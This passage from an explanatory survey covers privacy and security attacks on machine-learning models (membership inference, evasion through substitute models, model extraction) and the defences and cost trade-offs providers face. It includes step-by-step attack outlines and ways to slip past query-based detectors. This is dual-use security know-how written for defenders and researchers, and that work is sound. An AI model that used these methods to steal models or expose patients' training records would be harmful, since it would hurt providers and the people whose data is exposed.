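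Their own attack, LiRA (short for likelihood ratio attack), judges each record separately:

1. The attacker collects data that resemble the provider's and trains many *reference models* (another name for shadow models) on random samples of them. She includes the scan in the training data of half the models and leaves it out of the other half.
2. She notes the probability $p$ that each model gives to the scan's correct class and converts it to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because these values roughly follow a bell curve.
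3. She fits one normal distribution to the models that saw the scan and another to the models that didn't.
4. She sends the scan to the target and calculates how much likelier its answer is under the first distribution than under the second.
5. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, she concludes that the scan was a member.

Suppose the models that saw the scan typically give its correct grade a probability of 0.99, and the others 0.90. These become 4.6 and 2.2 on the new scale. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and the target's probability is 0.985, the ratio is about 6.6.

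The assumption about the attacker's data affects the first step. If her scans come from a different camera, her reference models may give the patient's scan 0.90 only because of that difference. The hospital's model might give 0.985 to any scan from the hospital's camera, including ones it never trained on. She would then mistake the effect of the camera for evidence that the patient's scan was in the training data.

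The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Carlini and colleagues argue for judging attacks at very low false positive rates, because an attack that exposes a few people with near certainty does more harm than one slightly better than guessing about everybody. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, while the simple attack identified none. LiRA is still the main benchmark, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

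### What happens when the reference data are wrong

Carlini and colleagues also varied the attacker's data. The attacker's success didn't change when her images came from the same collection as the target's but didn't overlap with them. When the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the reference models on similar pictures from ImageNet, the true positive rate fell. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) also found a noticeable fall with these two sources, even with equal amounts of data.

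*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) reports results for three attacks. Its own attack, RMIA, checks whether the target model is unusually confident on a record compared with other records from the population. Attack-R compares the target's error with the errors of the reference models, and the version of LiRA used here relies only on reference models that were not trained on the record. The target was trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker had four reference models. The table shows the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member (50% for guessing).

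| Method | Members found, CIFAR-10 references | Members found, CINIC-10 references | AUC, CIFAR-10 references | AUC, CINIC-10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA | 2.91% | 0.22% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| LiRA | 0.97% | 0.03% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Attack-R | 0.65% | 0.04% | 63.5% | 61.5% |

All three methods lost more than nine-tenths of their confident identifications, while the AUC barely moved. This may explain why *Membership-Doctor* (2022) found the opposite, that attacks worked almost as well with reference data from another distribution, including pictures from the internet. Most papers of that period measured average success, which can hide a large loss at low false positive rates. In Carlini and colleagues' test, the AUC even rose when the data shifted, and they couldn't explain why.

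The similarity of an attacker's data to the training data seems to matter more than its quantity. The membership inference attack RMIA found 1.19% of members with a single reference model trained on CIFAR-10, over five times as many as with four models trained on CINIC-10. RMIA also needs other records for comparison, but in a test with 254 reference models, 250 such records worked about as well as 25,000.

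An attacker who has no suitable records could generate some. *Inference Attacks* (2024) describes sampling each feature from its known distribution. If she knows how common each age and diagnosis is among a hospital's patients, she can combine them at random, though some of the resulting records would be implausible, such as a seven-year-old with a disease of old age. For text, she can instead compare the model's score on a passage with its scores on slightly reworded versions, which requires no reference models. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) reports that such attacks often do less well than those with reference models, but calls the usual assumption of closely matching data "arguably unrealistic". Her data may also lack whole classes. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) reports that earlier work on shifted data had not covered this case.

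### Tests that detected dates instead of members

To test a membership inference attack, a researcher needs records that were in the training data and comparable records that weren't. For a small classifier, splitting a dataset at random provides both. The developers of large language models rarely publish their training data or set aside a matching sample, so researchers have had to assemble the two groups afterwards.

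Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such test sets. They wrote simple classifiers that looked only at the records and never queried a model. If the two groups had come from the same distribution, these "blind" classifiers could only have guessed. Instead, they beat the best published attack on all eight, including these four:

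| Test set | False positive rate | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages (WikiMIA) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books (Gutenberg) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers, adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A program that looked only for dates identified 52.3% of the members, and one that counted words did far better. Comparing papers from February and March 2023 removed most, but not all, of the difference. "GPT-4" and a phrase from one conference's template were about 25 times as common in the March papers, because OpenAI released GPT-4 and the conference had its deadline that month.

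These results leave open whether language models keep their training data private, because an attack could score well in the tests by recognising old text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that no attack's false positive rate can be known in practice without properly sampled non-members. A provider has the same problem when it measures a detector's false alarms on training images instead of real clients' queries.

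Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a much cleaner test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to a billion parameters. Each experiment used a fixed pool of text from C4, a public collection of web text, and trained every model on a random half of it, so members and non-members came from the same distribution. With 128 reference models, LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed between 55% and 70% when each model saw its training text once, as is common in large training runs. Models leaked more when they saw text repeatedly. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 62% after one pass through its data and 74% after two passes through half as much data.

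The attacker in these experiments had ideal data and trained 128 models as large as the target. Nobody outside a large company could train that many models the size of a commercial chatbot, and an outsider wouldn't have a random half of the chatbot's training pool either. But the largest model in the experiments is small by current standards, and vulnerability didn't rise or fall steadily with size, so the results can't simply be extended to commercial models.

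### Audits can overstate or miss a leak

Providers use the same attacks to audit their own models, and an audit that uses better data than any attacker has will overstate the risk. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, identify LiRA's threshold as one source of this error. Auditors usually set it from the target's scores for known members and non-members. An attacker doesn't know which records are members, so she has to set the threshold from her reference models.

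The difference was small for an overconfident CIFAR-10 classifier but large for one trained with standard measures against overfitting. With the auditor's threshold, every record that LiRA flagged was a member. With the attacker's threshold, an average of 91% were members if one in ten candidates was a member, and 67% if one in a hundred was. These percentages varied a lot between targets. The records that LiRA flagged at the strictest settings also changed considerably when Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole experiment, so a single audit is a poor way to choose which patients to protect.

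Ordinary good practice in training helped too. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, measures against overfitting reduced the share of members found from 10.3% to 2.7%. Starting from a model pre-trained on ImageNet reduced it to 0.5%, and test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. These figures still use the auditor's threshold. Pre-training protects only the records used afterwards, not the pictures in ImageNet.

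Even Jebreel and colleagues' more realistic attacker can train 256 reference models on data from the target's own distribution. Most outsiders would do worse.

The opposite error is easy to make with poor reference data. An auditor who attacked the CIFAR-10 target using LiRA and four reference models trained on CINIC-10 would find 0.03% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and might call the model safe. RMIA with four reference models trained on CIFAR-10 finds almost a hundred times as many members for the same target. An outside auditor is especially likely to make this error, because only the provider can be sure of having data from $P$.

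A hospital could therefore run the audit twice, once with its own held-out scans and once with scans an outsider could collect. If the first audit finds many members and the second finds few, the patients' privacy depends on nobody else getting scans like the hospital's, but the university partner already has 8,000 of them.

Any average would also hide the patients most at risk. Carlini and colleagues added unusual images to CIFAR-10's training data and found their presence easier to detect than that of typical images. In a hospital, the unusual images might be scans of patients with rare diseases.

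### Differential privacy avoids the guess

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

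(The version that people use in practice adds a very small allowance, $\delta$, to the right-hand side.) Take $S$ to be the models that would lead an attacker to declare a certain scan a member. The left side can then be her true positive rate for that scan and the right side $e^{\varepsilon}$ times her false positive rate, so

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}.$$

The definition doesn't depend on her data, her reference models or the number of queries she sends. The limit holds even if she has every other record in the training set and can inspect the model's parameters. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, she can identify at most 0.27% of members. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, at most about 2.7% of the people she names will be members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the same formula allows her to identify every member, so the guarantee provides little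 protection.

The usual method caps each training example's influence on every update to the model, then adds random noise. Jebreel and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of extra computation and makes the model less accurate, which has kept many providers from adopting it. Carlini and colleagues saw preliminary signs that even settings too weak for a meaningful guarantee might stop LiRA. A provider that relies on those settings is still guessing at the attacker's method and data, because a better attack or better reference data could succeed.

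The provider also has to decide whether the guarantee covers each record or each person. If it sets $\varepsilon = 1$ per scan and one patient contributes five scans, the patient's guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon = 5$. Differential privacy protects individual records, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying or fooling the model.

### Preparing an evasion attack on another model

An attacker who wants to fool the target can do most of the work on a substitute model, whose parameters she can see:

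1. She trains a substitute for the same task, or downloads a model that somebody else trained.
2. She takes an image $x$ with true class $y$ and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the substitute's error $\ell$.
3. She moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the error,
$$x' = x + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_s(x), y)\big),$$
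and repeats this while keeping the total change too small to notice.
4. She sends the result to the target.

If the image also fools the target, the attack has *transferred*. Transfer depends on the two models separating the classes in similar ways. A substitute trained on holiday pictures to tell warblers apart by their wing bars probably shares some weaknesses with the provider's bird classifier. A substitute trained to tell chairs from tables won't have learned to detect wing bars, though it may respond to some of the same edges and textures.

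An attacker who wants to evade a model may not need a faithful copy of it. In Oliynyk and colleagues' extraction experiments, the substitute models reproduced at most half of their targets' mistakes. But a substitute used for evasion only has to be vulnerable to the same kinds of input changes as the target, which researchers believe is easier to achieve.

If the attacker can query the target model and see its scores, she can also attack it without a substitute model. She changes the image slightly, keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls, and tries again.

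### The combinations nobody had tried

In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 evasion attacks on image classifiers by four assumptions about the attacker. The first two are whether she can query the target before her final attempt and, if so, whether she sees only the label, the top few scores or all the scores. The other two are how much her data overlap with the target's (not at all, partly or completely) and whether she has enough data to train a useful model. They found no attack for 12 of the 24 possible combinations.

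All eight combinations in which the attacker has plenty of data from a different distribution are empty, though Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice. Oliynyk and colleagues made the same point about extraction with problem-domain data, which researchers had also neglected. The gap is partly due to how attackers are classified, because one who downloads a model trained on similar images counts as having no data of her own.

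Researchers had also paid little attention to services that return only the top few scores, although many commercial services work this way. Suya and colleagues found only one existing attack designed for them. They adapted a stronger attack, which had relied on seeing every score, to a service that returns only the top class and its score. With up to 100,000 queries per image, the adapted attack clearly beat the existing one, but an attack that used only the label mostly did better still.

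More information should help an attacker, so this result probably reflects weak attacks. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded. A provider that switches from returning all scores to returning only the top one can't assume that attackers' success rate will fall most of the way to the label-only rate, because someone may find a better way to use the remaining score.

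In a second experiment, Suya and colleagues corrected an unfair comparison. An earlier paper had reported that its attack, which used four substitute models, needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which used none. They gave the Square Attack the same four models by first trying images prepared on the substitutes, then running the Square Attack only on the images that failed to transfer.

| Attack | Success | Average queries per image |
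|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| Earlier attack with substitutes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after trying transfer | 100% | 117 |

If the images that failed to transfer needed about as many queries as before, roughly 95% of all the images must have worked at the first attempt. But neither experiment tested the most realistic combination, an attacker with plenty of partly similar data.

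Researchers had also been stopping their attacks too early. One transfer attack that tried to produce a particular wrong class succeeded less than 20% of the time after the usual 40 steps, but nearly 80% of the time when it ran for longer. The extra steps run on the attacker's own computer, so the provider can't count them. The attacker does have trouble knowing when to stop, because the images fool her substitute models almost immediately and she would have to query the target to find out how well they work against it.

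These results matter for defences that store each client's recent queries and look for long runs of near-copies. Such defences can detect an attacker who adjusts one image thousands of times, but not one whose image transfers from a substitute model at the first attempt. They therefore rely on attackers lacking a good substitute, much as PRADA relied on them lacking natural images.

### Which attack depends most on data?

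The same assumptions mislead defences against membership inference. The attacker needs the record she is asking about and, for the strongest methods, data close to $P$, but extra queries help her very little. On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 5.6% of members with one query per image and 8.4% with 18 shifted or mirrored versions, and using 162 versions gave no further improvement. The model's probabilities do help her, and Carlini and colleagues left open whether label-only attacks can identify members at low false positive rates.

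Evasion depends most on access. An attacker who can query the target and see every score succeeds almost every time, even with no data. Hiding most of the scores hinders her far more than it would hinder someone copying a model with suitable photographs. Her data becomes decisive only if she can't query the target at all, because she must then rely entirely on a substitute model trained on that data.

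Extraction lies between membership inference and evasion, because an attacker can partly substitute data, queries and detailed outputs for one another. Oksuz and colleagues report a case in which an attacker needed 1,000 queries to build a digit classifier with 95% accuracy from labels alone, but only ten when the queries returned gradients.

The same restriction can therefore affect some attacks much more than others. A limit of 1,000 queries per account would stop a data-free extraction attack that used a single account, and would make evasion without a substitute model much harder. It would still let an attacker with good reference data check 55 patients at 18 queries each.

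## When the estimate is uncertain, which attacker should the defence be built for?

Even a careful estimate gives the provider only a probability, such as the hospital's 80% chance that some client already holds enough scans, and the provider still has to choose a defence. It could prepare for the strongest attacker it considers plausible, prepare for the most likely one, or rely on measures that work about equally well whatever data the attacker has.

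### The strongest plausible attacker

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences against evasion that the developers had tested too gently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrates attacks on seven. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 such defences across that paper and two others.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to better testing, asks developers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, and to design new attacks against it. Existing attacks aren't enough, because their designers tuned them to older defences. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs's principle (1883) holds that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its design.

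A defence may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues don't apply these two conditions to training data, but a provider could. The birdwatching society's archive doesn't meet the first. If a member copies the photographs, the provider can't replace them as it would a password, because another archive of the same species would look much the same.

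The guide doesn't require a defence against unlimited attackers, and it treats access to training data as varying from one attacker to another. It therefore supports assuming that the attacker knows about the detector. Whether to assume that she also has suitable data depends on how easily outsiders can collect it.

Carlini and colleagues also point out that ordinary testing misses rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker looks for one deliberately. Rare failures matter most for evasion, where one bad input may be enough. Someone copying a model needs thousands of useful answers, so a provider worried about extraction should test many kinds of attacker rather than search for a single harmful query.

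The main objection is that the protection also burdens honest clients. If the attacker's queries look exactly like theirs, no detector can tell them apart, and the provider can only make the service worse or more expensive for everyone. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car's classifier isn't obviously improved if it resists tiny alterations to stop signs but misreads ordinary signs more often.

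### The likeliest attacker

Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that anyone would bother with the tiny alterations. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. A security company gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left its detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks that people in the field had known for decades. In a contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, but the winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so comparing queries alone would miss the extra time the winners took.

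Apruzzese and colleagues recommend judging how likely an attack is by weighing the attacker's likely benefit against what she would have to spend, including time. The provider then multiplies this likelihood by the damage and pays for a defence only if the risk justifies it. In a 2023 talk on their paper, they added that a defence is still valuable if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Published attacks may also look stronger than they are. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, recent studies report evasion rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks work less well on real cloud services.

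Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate how much accuracy a provider should give up for a model that resists evasion. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $r$ the share of queries that are attacks, and $k$ the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the resistant model makes only its usual errors. Leaving out training costs, their starting equation gives a break-even loss of accuracy of

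$$z = \frac{k\,r\,A}{1-r+k\,r}.$$

With $A = 95\%$, $r = 1\%$ and equal costs, $z$ is 0.95 points, so the resistant model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the provider could give up 8.7 points of accuracy. The acceptable loss depends heavily on this cost ratio, which few providers will know well.

A provider can also misjudge which attacks are likely. Raff and colleagues call model theft unrealistic, arguing that building a model should be easier and that a copy always lags behind the original. Less than a year later, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish accounts of large-scale copying. If those accounts are accurate, several well-funded companies thought copying was worthwhile. Raff and colleagues also dismiss an attack that copied a translation service for one pair of languages, because covering all its languages would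 take over 5,000 repetitions. But a company that only wanted to translate between English and German would need to run the attack only once.

The two camps partly agree, because both see a use for assuming a strong attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues think it is appropriate for researchers to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, although companies can't afford to test for everything. Oliynyk and colleagues consider attacks with strong assumptions more useful for finding a defence's worst case, but also call for research on more practical attacks.

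Researchers still disagree about whether a defence succeeds if it only makes attacks more expensive. Apruzzese and colleagues say this is the purpose of security. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. The answer depends on the size of the increase. Nine more seconds on the attacker's own computer cost her nothing, but an increase from 10,000 queries to 20 million would raise her bill from \$10 to \$20,000 at the earlier price of \$0.001 per query.

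### Measures that depend less on her data

Differential privacy limits membership inference without requiring the provider to guess what data the attacker has, but it doesn't prevent model extraction, where an attacker copies the model. To defend against extraction, a provider can reduce what each answer reveals, make answers harder to obtain, or make a copy harder to use.

A service that returns only labels, without confidence scores, doesn't have to judge who is asking. This hinders attackers with poor data more than those with good data, so its effectiveness still depends partly on what data the attacker is assumed to have. It also takes the scores away from every honest client, including a clinic that sends low-confidence scans to a specialist.

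Atli and colleagues suggest charging each customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would cost about \$150 at Google's price. An attacker who spread her queries over 2,000 accounts would then pay \$300,000. She could still copy the model from one account for \$150, but the provider would have her whole query history in one place. However, an honest client who needs only 500 answers would also pay \$150, instead of nothing or less than a dollar. Stolen payment cards would weaken the measure further.

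**Proof of work** requires the client's computer to solve a puzzle before each answer, and the provider can check the solution almost instantly. This suits free or anonymous services, which have no payments to rely on. But if each puzzle takes one second, 100,000 queries need only 28 hours of computing, or about \$1.40 at an assumed \$0.05 an hour. The provider could give harder puzzles to suspicious clients, but it would then need a detector and an assumption about the attacker's data.

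Atli and colleagues describe DAWN, a watermarking scheme in which the provider occasionally returns a false answer and records it. A substitute trained on those answers learns some of the same errors. If the attacker puts the substitute online, the provider can query it and check for those errors. Atli and colleagues report that this works against Knockoff nets, but it doesn't prevent copying and can't expose a copy that a clinic uses only in its own offices. The false answers may also be unacceptable in services such as malware detection.

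The provider can forbid clients by contract to train models on its answers. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law protects a model as a trade secret only until it leaks. A contract could at least give the hospital a claim against a clinic that signed it, but it would do little against someone with a false name and a reseller's account.

Except for contracts, these measures affect every client, while a good detector inconveniences only the few it wrongly flags. A provider accepts the wider inconvenience so that it can depend less on its estimate of the attacker.

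### Choosing between a detector and label-only output

An example with invented numbers shows how precise the estimate has to be. Suppose a detector leaves an extraction attack a 10% chance of success if the attacker lacks in-distribution data and a 90% chance if she has them. Label-only output leaves it a 50% chance in both cases. If $h$ is the probability that she has the data, the detector leaves her an overall chance of

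$$0.1(1-h) + 0.9h = 0.1 + 0.8h.$$

This equals 50% when $h$ is 50%. A provider that puts $h$ between 10% and 40% can choose the detector without refining its estimate. More research is worthwhile only if it could move the estimate of $h$ across 50%.

A provider that plans for the worst case would compare 90% with 50% and choose label-only output, even if it thought $h$ was only 1%. If $h$ were 1%, the detector would have left the attacker a 10.8% chance of success.

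Planning for the most likely attacker can also lead to the worse defence. Suppose label-only output leaves the attacker a 30% chance of success instead of 50%, and $h$ is 40%. The most likely attacker then has no data, and she succeeds 10% of the time against the detector and 30% against label-only output. But the detector's overall figure is 42%, compared with 30% for label-only output, because the less likely attacker nearly always beats the detector. With these numbers, the two defences are equally good at $h = 25\%$.

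The break-even point also moves if the effect of label-only output depends on whether the attacker has the data, as the experiments suggest it does. If label-only output leaves a 35% chance without the data and a 55% chance with them, the break-even point is about 42%.

The next comparison includes the cost to honest clients. Suppose a successful copy costs the provider \$200,000. False alarms from the detector cost \$10,000 a year in lost business and support, and label-only output costs \$50,000 because some clients need the scores. With no defence, an attack succeeds 90% of the time whatever data the attacker has. The table again uses the original 50% for label-only output and gives the expected total cost per year.

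| Serious attempts | $h$ | Detector | Label-only | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 30% | \$78,000 | \$150,000 | \$180,000 |
| One a year | 60% | \$126,000 | \$150,000 | \$180,000 |
| One a year | 95% | \$182,000 | \$150,000 | \$180,000 |
| One every four years | 30% | \$27,000 | \$75,000 | \$45,000 |
| One every four years | 60% | \$39,000 | \$75,000 | \$45,000 |
| One every four years | 95% | \$53,000 | \$75,000 | \$45,000 |

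With one attempt a year, the detector is now cheaper than label-only output until $h$ reaches 75%, because it costs honest clients less. With one attempt every four years, label-only output is never worth its cost, and the provider should use neither defence if attackers almost certainly have the data. The frequency of attacks can matter as much as the attacker's data, and other providers can learn little about their own attack frequency from the disclosed campaigns.

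### A defence can change the attacker's data

The calculation treats $h$ as fixed, but installing the detector can raise $h$ because it makes in-distribution data more useful to attackers. In this example, having such data raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 90% when the detector is in place, but makes no difference when there is no defence.

If a copy is worth $V$ to the attacker, the data are now worth $0.8V$. The 20,000 web photographs of birds in the earlier example cost \$1,000, so if they resemble the archive closely enough to pass the detector, she should buy them whenever $V$ exceeds \$1,250.

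Suppose 30% of attackers have such data when the provider installs the detector, so that 34% of attacks succeed. If half of the other attackers later obtain such data, $h$ rises to 65% and the success rate to 62%, which is worse than with label-only output. The two defences would have equal success rates if about 29% of the others obtained it. A provider that measured $h$ only before installing the detector would miss the increase.

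Some attackers would give up instead, which counts as a success for the detector. If suitable records cost \$20 each and she needs 5,000, the data cost \$100,000 and are worth buying only if the copy is worth more than \$125,000 to her. At that price she might also pay for labels and train her own model, which fits Shafran and colleagues' argument about incentives. A detector is therefore more likely to keep working where data are expensive as well as rare.

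Gilmer and colleagues discuss whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of her inputs and train a model to handle them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt to the finished model, and no fixed set of training examples will prepare it for that. Spammers and defenders repeatedly adapt to each other, so a filter updated to catch last week's spam is still useful. Reacting is less effective against extraction, because blocking the attacker next week doesn't undo her copying the model this week.

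### Finding the point where a defence fails

Oliynyk and colleagues say that extraction research still needs general guidelines for testing defences, like those that exist for evasion. A provider can build tests from the threat model by attacking the service with every combination of data grade, query budget and output type. For example, four grades of data, four budgets and three output types make 48 combinations, or 96 tests when each is run with and without the defence.

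The budgets should include sizes that researchers have rarely tested. In the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, hardly any experiments used between 50,000 and 100,000 queries, or between 500,000 and a million. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend counting any queries the attacker uses to check her copy, and comparing the total with the size of the target's training set. Ten thousand queries is twice the size of a training set of 5,000 photographs, but only 1% of the size of a set of a million.

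The attacker in these tests should know about the defence and try to get round it. If the defence filters unusual images, she could train a similar filter and send only images that pass it. If it gives false answers, she could discard any that disagree with her own model. She could also split her queries over more accounts. Since a real attacker would choose whichever method works best, the provider should record the attacker's best result for each combination, not the average.

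One way to detect weak tests is to look for what Gilmer and colleagues call *hardness inversion*, where an attacker with more information does worse than one with less. She could have ignored the extra information, so the tests haven't found her best attack. In the MISLEADER tests, for example, labels alone gave a much better copy of the defended model than full probabilities did, although the two attackers' data weren't quite the same. The same check applies to data and queries, since an attacker can leave some of either unused.

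Testing mixtures of data also helps, because a defence may fail well before all the attacker's queries are realistic. Suppose the bird provider tests its detector against attackers who send 20,000 pictures, some from the web and the rest from an image generator. These results are invented, and the costs use the earlier formula for web photographs.

| Web photographs | Cost of photographs | Copy, no defence | Copy, detector |
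|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$0 | 58% | 20% |
| 2,000 | \$550 | 62% | 45% |
| 5,000 | \$625 | 66% | 61% |
| 10,000 | \$750 | 69% | 67% |
| 20,000 | \$1,000 | 72% | 71% |

If the provider considers a copy above 60% accuracy a serious loss, the detector fails once an attacker has between 2,000 and 5,000 web photographs. The provider could report that the detector works against generated pictures but fails against an attacker who spends about \$625 on photographs. That result is more informative than an average over all the tests, and a reader who disagrees about what attackers can obtain can still use it.

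Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model doesn't count as breaking the defence, though it may show that the defence is of limited use. That is a fair rule for judging research, but a provider can lose its model to attacks inside or outside the threat model, so it needs to know how the defence performs against both.

### Signs that the assumption is wrong

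Carlini and colleagues want threat models that an experiment could contradict. A provider can apply the same standard to its assumption about the attacker's data by deciding in advance what evidence in live traffic would lead it to revise that assumption.

A quiet detector is poor evidence that attackers lack data, because attackers with good data don't set it off. The attackers it does catch are misleading too. Return to the detector in the invented example, and treat every failed attack as one that the provider catches. If 30% of attackers have in-distribution data, the share among those caught is

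$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 4.5\%.$$

Among attackers who succeed, 79% have good data. A provider that looked only at the attackers it had caught would conclude that hardly any had good data.

The provider can correct for this. The detector and label-only output were equal at $h = 50\%$, where 10% of caught attackers would have in-distribution data. If that share rises above 10%, the provider should reconsider the detector, even though about nine in ten caught attackers still send unusual queries. With only 20 caught attackers, the threshold is two, so chance could easily push the count to either side. The correction also relies on detection rates from the provider's own tests, which may be wrong for real attackers.

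Other signs don't depend on the detector catching anyone:

- A customer turns out to be linked to a banned account, and its queries look much more like the training data than the banned account's did.
- A rival's model repeats the provider's watermarked errors, although no account that received them had raised an alarm.
- An employee with an ordinary account and a small budget copies the model without being stopped.
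- A new account sends pictures of all 200 species in nearly equal numbers and passes the filter, and the client can't explain why. A museum could.

Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions by having people relabel the inputs. For evasion, this puts an upper limit on how common successful attacks could be, because each one produces a wrong answer. It wouldn't work for extraction, where the attacker wants correct answers and usually gets them. The provider would instead have to investigate who is behind a random sample of accounts, including ones that look normal.
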